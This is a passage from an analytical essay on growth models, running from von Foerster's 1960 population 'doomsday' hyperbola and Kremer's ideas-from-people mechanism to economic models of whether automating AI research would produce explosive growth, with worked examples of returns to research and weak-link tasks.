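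The 1960 paper gives enough information to estimate when its formula had to fail. If halving the birth rate would have stopped growth, there were about two births for every death, and the growth rate a was about half the birth rate. At a constant birth rate, even abolishing death would only have doubled a. In the formula, a equals k/τ, where τ is the time remaining, so a doubles once half the time remaining in 1960 has passed, which is in 1993. After that, even an immortal population would have needed a rising birth rate to stay on the curve.

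The demographers had raised a weaker objection of the same kind. According to The Week, they pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby. But the formula's doubling time is about half the time remaining, so it doesn't drop below nine months until the middle of 2025, and anyone relying on this objection would have trusted the curve for far too long.

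The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." A fit to N alone could not reveal the coming change, because the same rise in a can come from more births or from fewer deaths. The data showed that growth had accelerated, but not how much further deaths could fall or what parents would do when fewer of their children died. Spears says that specialists in 1960 already understood where growth came from, so the missing information existed in a different field.

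Birchenall argues that the authors mistook the conditions of their own time for permanent ones. He gives the example of an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolates the growth that followed the invention of farming and so expects today's population by the year 1000.

### A break around 1700

If N follows a hyperbola with p = 2, 1/N falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the date when N becomes infinite. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) refitted the curve with modern data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. He plotted 1/N from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found several regimes, whereas von Foerster had seen one.

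Until about 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially, and so slowly that it needed 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then became super-exponential. Yakovenko describes both periods with a single equation:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

Apart from the constants, this is Moravec's equation for humans and computers working together, so growth is nearly exponential while N is small and hyperbolic once N is large. When fitted to the data from before 1700, the equation has its singularity in the year 3130.

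Population growth sped up abruptly around 1700. The same equation fits the data after that date, but with C about four times smaller, so a given population grows roughly four times as fast and the singularity shifts to 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He supports this with a nearly linear relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000, although that relation would also appear if some third factor had driven both.

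The jump weakens one of the 1960 paper's better arguments. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110. On Yakovenko's data, someone who fitted the curve in 1700 would have been off by 1,100 years. The equation describes acceleration within each period quite well, but the largest acceleration in the record appears as a change in the equation's constants.

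After 2000 the points for 1/N rise above the straight line. To describe this, Yakovenko borrows a formula from quantum physics that lets a curve approach zero and turn back:

1/N = √((t* − t)² + τ²)/C

Here τ is a constant, 32 years, rather than the time remaining, and it replaces the singularity with a finite peak. In this model, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He justifies the change by arguing that hyperbolic growth must fail once its timescale shrinks to a human lifespan.

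His account of the past is much more convincing than this forecast. The UN's population estimate for 2026 is already above the peak he predicts, though he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. He predicts that world population will then fall by an average of 1.1 per cent a year, while Japan, the standard example of a shrinking country, is losing 0.77 per cent a year, according to Nautilus. His formula makes the fall mirror the rise and uses no data on births. Yakovenko anticipates the objection about timing and argues that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is a fair defence of the broad pattern, but it concedes that the predicted date could be wrong by that much.

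Johansen and Sornette had earlier shown that such data give only a rough date. They fitted curves with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 to the population record, and all three captured the acceleration. When they estimated the date from the data, the best fit was 2078, with an exponent p of about 1.5, compared with von Foerster's 2. After adding oscillations around the curve and using data on world output and stock markets, they preferred 2052 ± 10. They interpreted the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, and thought the transition might already have begun when population growth peaked in 1970.

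### More people, more ideas

None of these fits explains why growth should rise with population. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the hyperbola follows from it in a few steps.

Suppose that output depends on technology A, population N and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·N^α

The exponent α is below 1 because additional workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is therefore A·N^(α−1). Kremer follows Malthus in assuming that population adjusts until output per person is just enough to live on, at some level m. Solving for N gives

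N = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people. The second half of the loop is that each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once it exists. Technology then grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, (dA/dt)/A = cN. Since N is a power of A, the percentage growth rate of N is 1/(1−α) times that of A, so

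dN/dt = (c/(1−α))·N²

This is von Foerster's equation with p = 2. Yakovenko's two-part equation has a similar derivation, in which population and "fitness" (his term for knowledge, technology and infrastructure) each raise the other's growth rate.

The result does not need ideas to stay equally easy to find. Let λ measure how far research adds up when more people do it, with values below 1 for duplicated work, and let β measure how quickly ideas become harder to find as A rises. Technology then grows at the rate c·N^λ·A^(−β), and the same steps give

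p = 1 + λ − β(1 − α)

With α at two-thirds, λ = 1 and β = 1, p is still 1.67. The singularity disappears only when β reaches three times λ. The historical loop was robust because population responded so strongly to technology that a small improvement in farming produced many more potential inventors.

The mechanism also implies that isolated societies with more people should progress faster, which Kremer checked with a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, cut several regions off from one another. When European sailors reconnected them after 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology and population density as by land area. Eurasia and Africa together came first, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, where the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. Five regions can be ordered in 120 ways,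 so the match is unlikely to be chance. But large landmasses also have more climates and more species to domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate those advantages from the effect of having more inventors. I think the test gives the mechanism modest support.

The equations behave quite differently once higher incomes no longer lead families to have more children. If population N stays constant, technology A grows at the rate c·N^λ·A^(−β), which gives exponential growth when β is zero and slower-than-exponential growth when β is positive. Kremer's full model allows for this by letting population growth decline at high incomes. The mechanism can therefore be right about most of history without predicting a singularity today. It is more useful than a fitted hyperbola because it identifies the link between income and family size, whose failure would end the acceleration.

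### A curve or a series of steps

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted the same history, using estimates of world output over two million years, with three exponential modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. In round figures, output doubled every 200,000 years or more under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or less under industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred during each mode, and its growth rate rose on the order of a hundredfold from one mode to the next.

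On this reading, growth is steady for long periods and then changes speed, and no quantity becomes infinite. Hanson noted that if the pattern continued, a new mode might appear within a century and double the economy in days or weeks, though he said the data only weakly suggested this. His caution is right, because three modes provide only two transitions from which to predict a third.

The two readings have different implications for the present. On a hyperbola, growth must keep speeding up, but growth in world output was fastest around the 1960s and has been slower since. Steps allow a long plateau, so Hanson's version fits recent decades better. Yakovenko's break around 1700 also looks more like a step than a smooth curve. However, each new mode in Hanson's version needs its own growth rate and starting date, and the fit doesn't explain why the mode began, whereas Kremer's equation explains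 acceleration with far fewer assumptions.

David Roodman tried to give the hyperbola a fairer test. An ordinary fit treats every departure from the curve as an error that leaves the future untouched, whereas a plague or a war changes everything that comes after it. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he therefore used a stochastic differential equation, which adds a random push at every moment. With Y for world output, the non-random part is

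dY/dt = sY^p + δY

The constant s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ allows for steady growth or decay. Roodman fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BCE and estimated p at about 1.55, which means that each doubling of output tended to raise its percentage growth rate by almost half. He then used the model to simulate many futures. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with the simulated dates spread over decades.

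That spread covers random shocks within the model, but gives little indication of whether the model still applies. The time remaining is t* = 1/((p − 1)g), so with p at 1.55, reaching infinity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Actual growth was about 3 per cent, which with the same exponent gives a date around 2080. Roodman himself noticed that growth was faster than his model predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower in recent decades. Long runs of errors in one direction and then the other are what one would expect if the rules changed along the way. He still thought it a mistake to dismiss infinities that emerge from good models of the past, because they show that the system is unstable and that stable growth is itself an assumption.

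### How good are the ancient figures?

All of these exercises rely on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Von Foerster and colleagues took theirs from sources including two encyclopedias, the World Almanac, and a 1906 book of facts. Their formula puts the population in year 1 at about 95 million, while Johansen and Sornette give roughly 300 million. A single estimate that far above the formula's value would have raised the typical error to about 14 per cent or more, twice what von Foerster and colleagues reported, so their estimates for early dates must have been much lower than the modern figure.

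The difference affects the shape of the curve. The formula implies that population grew almost fivefold between year 1 and 1600, while Johansen and Sornette's figures show that it only doubled. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the 1960 fit extremely accurate from year 1 to 1958, and takes such results as a sign that simple laws describe social evolution. That assessment is defensible for the last three centuries of growth, but whether it holds for the first sixteen depends on which population estimates one uses.

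Later scholars have not settled the matter. The US Census Bureau's compilation of published estimates for year 1 runs from about 170 million to 400 million. If the population reached 600 million in 1600, the lower figure implies average growth of 0.08 per cent a year and the higher one 0.025 per cent. The growth rate for the whole period, which is needed to fit an equation relating growth to population, is therefore uncertain by a factor of three. For 10,000 BCE the published population estimates differ by a factor of ten.

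Estimates of ancient output are less reliable than those of ancient population. Johansen and Sornette used a series for world output by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, which they got from Hanson. For the distant past, DeLong had to infer income per person largely from population growth, so his series isn't independent evidence that output accelerated along with population. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that figures for the era before 1500 are too unreliable to favour a smooth hyperbola over a few separate bursts of growth. I find this hard to dispute. The record shows that growth is much faster today than in antiquity, but the path in between is too uncertain to determine an exponent.

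### Signs in the economic statistics

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used modern statistics rather than ancient history. He argued that they should show signs of an economic singularity if one were approaching.

His reasoning starts from the price of computing, which has fallen for decades. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the remaining human work limits growth as computing gets cheaper, and spending shifts towards that work. If it is above 1, businesses keep replacing labour with machines as they get cheaper, and a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. As that share approaches 100 per cent, output depends almost entirely on inputs the economy can itself produce. More output then buys more capital, which produces more output,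 without a shortage of workers slowing growth.

The data should then show capital's share of income rising, along with information technology's share of capital. Capital should be growing faster than output, productivity growth should be accelerating, and consumers should be spending a growing share of their money on the goods that computing makes cheap.

Nordhaus found that most of these signs were absent and concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth had slowed, and consumers were not shifting their spending fast enough. The shares of capital in general and of information technology had risen, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that on current trends a singularity would be about a century or more away.

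These tests improve on fitting curves to the past because they track the components of the mechanism, which von Foerster's fit did not, and anybody can repeat them as new data arrive. But they assume a gradual approach to the singularity. In Moravec's equation, the machines' contribution stays small until shortly before the singularity, so a slow-moving measure such as capital's share of national income might give little warning. Nordhaus's data also largely describe computers that help workers, not systems that do research on their own. The results are therefore good evidence against a singularity already under way in the economy of the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about one driven by a technology that the economy had barely begun to use.

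### Money in place of births

The most interesting argument for taking the old hyperbola seriously accepts that growth stopped following it. On this view, growth accelerated through a feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas, and the wealth from those ideas supported more people. In the twentieth century, richer societies began to have fewer children, so greater wealth no longer led to more people. But the loop could also work with researchers that aren't human. If a company can buy computers that do research as well as a person, wealth would again add researchers, and the historical acceleration could resume.

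Solomonoff's 1985 model already has this form, since money buys machines that join the research community. Such machines would also remove the two limits that stopped the human version. Parents decide how many children to have for reasons largely unrelated to the demand for inventors, whereas a firm will buy more machine researchers as long as they are profitable. And a person takes decades to raise and train, while a program can be copied quickly once the hardware exists, so Yakovenko's limit of one human lifespan would not apply.

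I think this argument shows that the failed 2026 prediction does not refute the feedback itself, because the formula failed for a reason specific to human families. The argument gives weaker reason to expect growth to return to the old curve. The repaired loop requires machines that can replace researchers in nearly all of their work, because if people are still needed for some of it, their number limits the pace. It also requires wealth to keep buying more research capacity, which depends on the cost of chips and electricity.

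Even if both conditions hold, the historical exponent does not carry over to machine researchers. In Kremer's model, the strength of the feedback came partly from land, through the eightfold rise in population that a doubling of technology allowed. For machine researchers, the corresponding number is how much extra research better technology makes it possible to buy or run, which two thousand years of population estimates do not measure.

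## How do economists model AI that does research?

Economists who model self-improving AI usually start from an equation about human inventors. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it because many earlier models predicted that growth would speed up as more people went into research, and the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. In the notation that most AI papers use, the equation is

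dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ sets how productive they are. The exponents λ (at most 1) and β (above 0) have the same meaning as in Kremer's model. Economists call the duplicated effort behind λ "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent. They call the growing scarcity of ideas behind β "fishing out", because people find the easy ideas first. Its effect is clearest in the percentage growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

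(dA/dt)/A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

At β = 0.5, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth rate once technology has quadrupled.

Solomonoff's 1985 model is the case λ = 1 and β = 0, in which nobody duplicates work and ideas never get harder to find.

### Why human research slows down

If L is constant, Jones's equation is the power law with p = 1 − β. Because p is below 1, technology keeps improving without limit but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Its growth is slower than exponential because each further percentage point of improvement takes more work. Suppose β = 0.5 and a technology at first improves by 10 per cent a year. After 20 years it has quadrupled and improves by 5 per cent a year. After 60 years it has grown sixteenfold and improves by 2.5 per cent a year.

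Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so in the long run, when the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year, technology grows by about (λ/β)·n per cent. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because of improving education and a rising share of the world's effort going into research, neither of which can continue forever.

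The main evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found research productivity falling sharply everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This mainly rules out β = 0, not an intelligence explosion. An eighteenfold increase in researchers is only a little over four doublings. At the usual rate of one doubling every two years, chip density doubled more than twenty times over the same period, so r for chip density was roughly 5. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

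### Replacing people with AI

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this kind of model to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems that handle the whole development cycle, from choosing questions and designing experiments to testing the next system, while the stock of hardware stays the same. The workforce then consists of running programs, and its size depends on how many of them the hardware can run. Ord writes this as

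L = C·A

C is the hardware available for research, and A is now algorithmic efficiency. If a better algorithm lets the same AI system run on half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Substituting C·A for L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this is the power law again, with p = 1 + λ − β. It blows up if p is above 1, which means λ is greater than β, or equivalently r = λ/β is greater than 1. (Ord uses r for the exponent p, which is above 1 exactly when λ/β is, but otherwise differs from it.) More hardware speeds up growth without changing p. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of chips would cut the time until blow-up by about a third.

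Efficiency, A, now affects progress both directly and through AI labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each effect by its elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of improvement that a one per cent change in A causes. The direct effect has an elasticity of 1 − β, which is below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI labour adds λ. Progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1, so Good's intelligence explosion happens in this model only if the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

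A singularity requires β to be less than λ, a stricter condition than in Kremer's model, where β only had to be less than three times λ. This is because doubling the efficiency of AI only doubles the number of copies, instead of multiplying the population by eight. But the AI workforce can grow much faster than a human one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce by a hundred within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

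Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* why the threshold is r = 1. They count research cumulatively, so 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100. Suppose 200 units of past research support an AI workforce that adds 2 units a month, or 1 per cent. Once the total reaches 400, adding 1 per cent takes 4 units a month, so the workforce must have doubled to keep the growth rate constant. If efficiency has more than doubled, the workforce has too, and growth speeds up.

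This also suggests a way to estimate r before AI takes over the work. While people do the research, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research workforce. Eth and Davidson used this method and concluded that r is probably above 1, though other estimates include values both above and below 1. The method assumes that λ and β are the same for AI labour as for human labour. Copies of one model might duplicate more work than people do because they tend to produce the same ideas, or less because they can share results instantly.

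Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), make a similar argument about the whole economy. Models of Jones's type generally produce explosive growth once people can turn output into more labour, which AI that substitutes for workers would allow. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument relatively strong because the same models describe both the distant past and recent steady growth fairly well. That record supports Jones's equation, but it comes from human labour, so it cannot show whether a thousand copies of a program can do the work of a thousand researchers.

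### Two worked cases

The time A takes to double is inversely proportional to its percentage growth rate, which varies as A^(λ−β). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden (2025) derive this rule for a slightly more general model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Each doubling of A takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before. The doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes a month, A becomes infinite after about 15 months.

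With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and p is 0.9. Each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit. A grows as the tenth power of time and never becomes infinite. The table compares these cases with r = 1, where every doubling takes equally long. Times are in units of the time taken by the first doubling.

| Doublings of A | Total growth | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.8 |
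|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 4.4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | about a thousandfold | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 30 | about a billionfold | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 14.9 | never | never |

For the first five doublings, the three cases would be hard to tell apart in real data. They separate clearly only after ten or twenty, so the difference between r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 matters much less if efficiency cannot improve that far.

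When r is below 1, progress slows from whatever pace the AI workforce sets at the start, but that pace could be high. Davidson and Houlden consider AI systems that replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their simple model, which gives half the weight in research to the computing used for experiments, the extra copies make progress 2.8 times faster and the extra speed another 5.5 times, or about 15 times in all. Extra speed helps more than extra copies because one fast researcher does not duplicate its own work. After considering other evidence, they choose a more cautious middle value of eight. If progress starts at eight times the human pace and r is 0.8, as in the second case, efficiency would have to improve a billionfold before progress fell back to the human pace.

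The value of r also does not determine how quickly progress accelerates, so two people who agree on r can disagree by a factor of two about how long the infinity takes to arrive. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the last, and the infinity arrives after 29 times the length of the first doubling instead of 15. These values of λ and β are close to Davidson and Houlden's own middle values, since giving half the weight to experiments halves the effective λ.

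### More AI or smarter AI?

If A rises a thousandfold in this model, the same hardware runs a thousand times as many AI researchers, but none of them is smarter than before. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, and notes that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains to be done. Yudkowsky had pointed out much the same gap in 2013.

Ord nevertheless considers the model something of a lower bound. AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and having this other way to make progress should not slow them down. The best strategy would presumably combine the two.

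Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether it makes sense to add up labour in this way. In Jones's equation, L is a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

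Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing. If hardware and human staff stay constant, research can keep accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing over more tasks, so the AI workforce does not grow.

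Whether this defeats the lower-bound argument depends on when the model starts. If AI already matches the best people at every research task by then, the copies are equivalent to Radford rather than to first-year students. Human science has also come a long way by adding researchers no cleverer than their predecessors. The lower bound therefore seems reasonable for a model that starts at that stage, unless later discoveries require a better mind than any human's. If the model starts earlier, L = C·A counts AI labour on tasks that AI cannot yet do, so the model may well be too optimistic.

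AI companies are still in the earlier period, though that period may not last long. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that AI did 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

The Radford example also suggests that the model could be too pessimistic. If no number of students can replace Radford, then perhaps no number of human-level AI systems could replace a considerably smarter one. The smarter system might find things that the extra copies never would, and an equation that only counts copies leaves this out.

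Davidson and Houlden try to account for smarter AI by converting gains in intelligence into an equivalent number of copies. In their model, software "doubles" whenever an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. More efficient training produces AI that is smarter as well as cheaper to run, so they count one doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software. Small machine-learning experiments give a figure of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, though Davidson and Houlden call such conversions speculative. Including the gains from greater intelligence makes the model more complete, but Ord's lower-bound argument no longer applies, because the estimate already counts them. The model also depends on an exchange rate between quality and quantity, and Tadepalli doubts that one exists for research as a whole.

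Tadepalli does accept such an exchange rate within a single task, where doing the work outstandingly well counts the same as doing it adequately at a lower cost. This is more plausible for speeding up a piece of code than for choosing a research direction. A thousand cheap attempts to speed up code can beat one brilliant attempt because a test will show which version is fastest, but nobody can quickly test a thousand research proposals.

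Even an explosion in A might not produce AI that is better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI find more efficient algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow capabilities, so AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms while its usefulness in other work rose much more slowly.

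## What happens when several loops interact and some tasks resist automation?

An AI workforce grows when algorithms improve, when chips improve, and when companies have more money to buy chips. AI could help with all three, and each kind of progress would speed up the others. An equation for algorithms alone can therefore fail to predict an explosion that the whole system would produce. It can also predict one that never happens, if research depends on something that stays scarce, such as human judgement or hardware for experiments. Economists study both possibilities with systems of equations.

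### Ideas and capital

One of the simplest systems comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Machines do all the research while people make the goods, and society saves part of the output in the form of new machines. With K for the stock of machines and λ equal to 1, technology and capital grow as

dA/dt = K·A^(1−β)

dK/dt = sA

where the constant s depends on how much people save. If K stayed constant, technology would follow Jones's equation with a fixed number of researchers, and there would be no singularity. If K were always equal to A, the exponent p would be 2 − β, and the power-law solution would blow up for any β below 1.

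The pair of equations is harder to solve, so Aghion and colleagues prove that it has a singularity without solving it. They multiply the growth rate of A by the growth rate of K, which cancels K and leaves sA^(1−β). Since A eventually grows faster than K, its growth rate must exceed the square root of this product, which is enough for a blow-up when β is below 1. Dividing one equation by the other shows that K ends up proportional to A^((1+β)/2), so the exponent p is (3 − β)/2. At β = 0.5 this is 1.25, compared with 1.5 if K grew in proportion to A. Having to build the machines doesn't change the threshold, but it doubles the time remaining at any given growth rate.

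Automating the production of goods has a weaker effect. If robots can build robots, and human researchers keep improving them at a steady percentage rate, the economy's growth rate rises exponentially but output stays finite at every date. In an example from Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Under standard assumptions, the saving rate cannot fall fast enough to prevent this acceleration.

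A singularity may not require machines to do all the research. Suppose the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. A 1 per cent increase in the output of one task then raises the total by a fixed percentage, however scarce the other tasks become. Suppose also that machines do a fraction f of the tasks in both research and production. If technology rises by 1 per cent, reinvestment eventually raises capital by 1/(1 − f) per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra capital supports f/β per cent more technology. A singularity occurs if the product of these two numbers exceeds 1. If β is 0.5, this happens when machines do more than a third of the tasks. The product is 0.67 when they do a quarter and 2 when they do half.

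The chapter's original proof of this result had a mistake in its last step. Charles Jones has since marked the error on his copy and thanked Philip Trammell, who found it and supplied a correct proof. Jones also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which he calls elegant.

### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a network of research sectors with two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, progress raises output, and the extra output pays for more research and computing. Growth is explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

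The exact condition for explosive growth depends on a matrix, or table, of the feedbacks between sectors. Each entry is the growth in one sector that a 1 per cent improvement in another can sustain. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it multiplies a particular mix of inputs while leaving their proportions unchanged. Growth is explosive if the largest eigenvalue is above 1. With only one sector, the matrix is a single number, the returns to research r, so the condition is r > 1.

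Two sectors can explode together even if neither would alone. Suppose AI does all software research and r is 0.8, as in the earlier case that slowed down. For chips, suppose r is 5, roughly what the historical data on chip density implied, but AI does only 8 per cent of the work, so 1 per cent more AI labour supports 0.4 per cent better chips. Better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers a company can run.

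| Growth sustained in | By 1% better software | By 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Chips | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If chips never improve, 2 per cent growth in software brings 2 per cent more AI labour, which can sustain only 1.6 per cent growth, so progress slows. Growth in chips alone slows even faster, since 1 per cent growth sustains only 0.4 per cent. If software grows by 2 per cent and chips by 1 per cent at the same time, AI labour grows by 3 per cent, which sustains 2.4 per cent growth in software and 1.2 per cent in chips. Both growth rates are 1.2 times what they were. This factor is the eigenvalue, and because it is above 1, growth accelerates.

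The example has an exact solution for some starting points. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5 for software, and λ = 1 and β = 0.2 for chips, software can grow as 1/(t* − t)^26 and chips as 1/(t* − t)^9. If software starts out improving at a continuous rate of 104 per cent a year and chips at 36 per cent, both become infinite after 25 years. From other starting points, the eigenvalue still shows there is a singularity, but finding its date generally requires a computer.

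Adding the economic loop can produce an explosion when the software and chip feedbacks alone would not. Suppose that those two feedbacks add up to 0.95, just too little for an explosion, that labour earns 60 per cent of income, and that AI has taken over a tenth of the work outside research. Then 1 per cent more AI labour raises output by 0.06 per cent directly, and by 0.1 per cent once people have reinvested some of the extra output in ordinary capital. If spending on chips rises in line with output, this adds 0.1 to the eigenvalue, bringing it to 1.05, which is enough for an explosion.

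Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their model, that if AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of goods, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. Automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the steady growth rate, and another 5 percentage points would make growth explosive. So small an increase is enough because, in a simple version of such a model, steady growth is proportional to 1/(1 − eigenvalue). An eigenvalue of 0.5 doubles growth, 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and at 1 no steady rate exists.

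In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity arrives within six years. They call the calibration illustrative and back-of-the-envelope. It takes the returns to research from historical estimates and matches recent trends in AI. By their account, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, so algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. At that growth rate, the one-equation formula t* = 1/((p − 1)g) gives six years for an exponent p of only 1.15, twelve years for 1.075 and about 45 years for 1.02. The six-year figure is therefore sensitive to small differences in the strength of the feedback, and Davidson and colleagues warn that close to the threshold the singularity could be many decades away.

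### Why a few scarce tasks matter so much

The 13 per cent threshold and the six-year simulation both assume that σ is 1. If σ is below 1, tasks are "weak links", and total output depends mostly on whichever task is scarcest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

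Let h be the share of research tasks that only people can do. Even if AI does everything else without limit, and all the human researchers move to the remaining tasks, research effort can rise by a factor of at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

Suppose AI does 13 per cent of the tasks, so h is 0.87. At σ = 0.5, an infinite amount of AI labour would raise research effort by only 32 per cent. At σ = 1, there is no cap, and every millionfold increase in AI labour multiplies research effort by six. Depending on σ, automating 13 per cent of tasks can therefore produce an explosion or have little effect.

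The cap rises steeply as h falls. With h at 5 per cent and σ at 0.3, research effort could grow up to 72-fold. But a factor of 20 in that figure comes from moving all the researchers to a twentieth of the tasks, which works only if they are good at those tasks. Without that move, the cap is 3.6-fold.

Aghion and colleagues work out how automation affects long-run growth when σ is below 1. If AI takes over a fixed share of research tasks and then stops, technology gets a one-time boost, and long-run growth again depends on the number of human researchers. If it takes over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth can settle at a steady exponential rate as the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At σ = 0.5, automating 3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 6 per cent a year. With r at 0.5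 and a constant human workforce, technology would grow by 3 per cent a year, even though people would do less than a tenth of the tasks after 80 years. A singularity requires AI to take over every task and β to be below 1.

They have a historical reason for thinking that σ is below 1. If it were above 1, people would not be essential to research, and accumulating ordinary capital could make incomes infinite without any further automation. The steady growth of the twentieth century does not fit that prediction. Even the enormous gains in computing have not made the economy grow faster, perhaps because other essential inputs have improved more slowly. Power stations, for example, have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits further gains. A superintelligence might do no better with such tasks, in which case even complete automation would not produce a singularity.

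### How slow could an explosion be?

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a March 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti, contains some of the most detailed numbers on weak links. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 for the whole economy. If machines became infinitely productive at everything software does today, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, output would rise by less than 1 per cent. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 18 per cent. With σ at 0.75 instead, it would more than triple. These figures hold the output of all other tasks constant, so they leave out whatever the displaced workers would go on to do.

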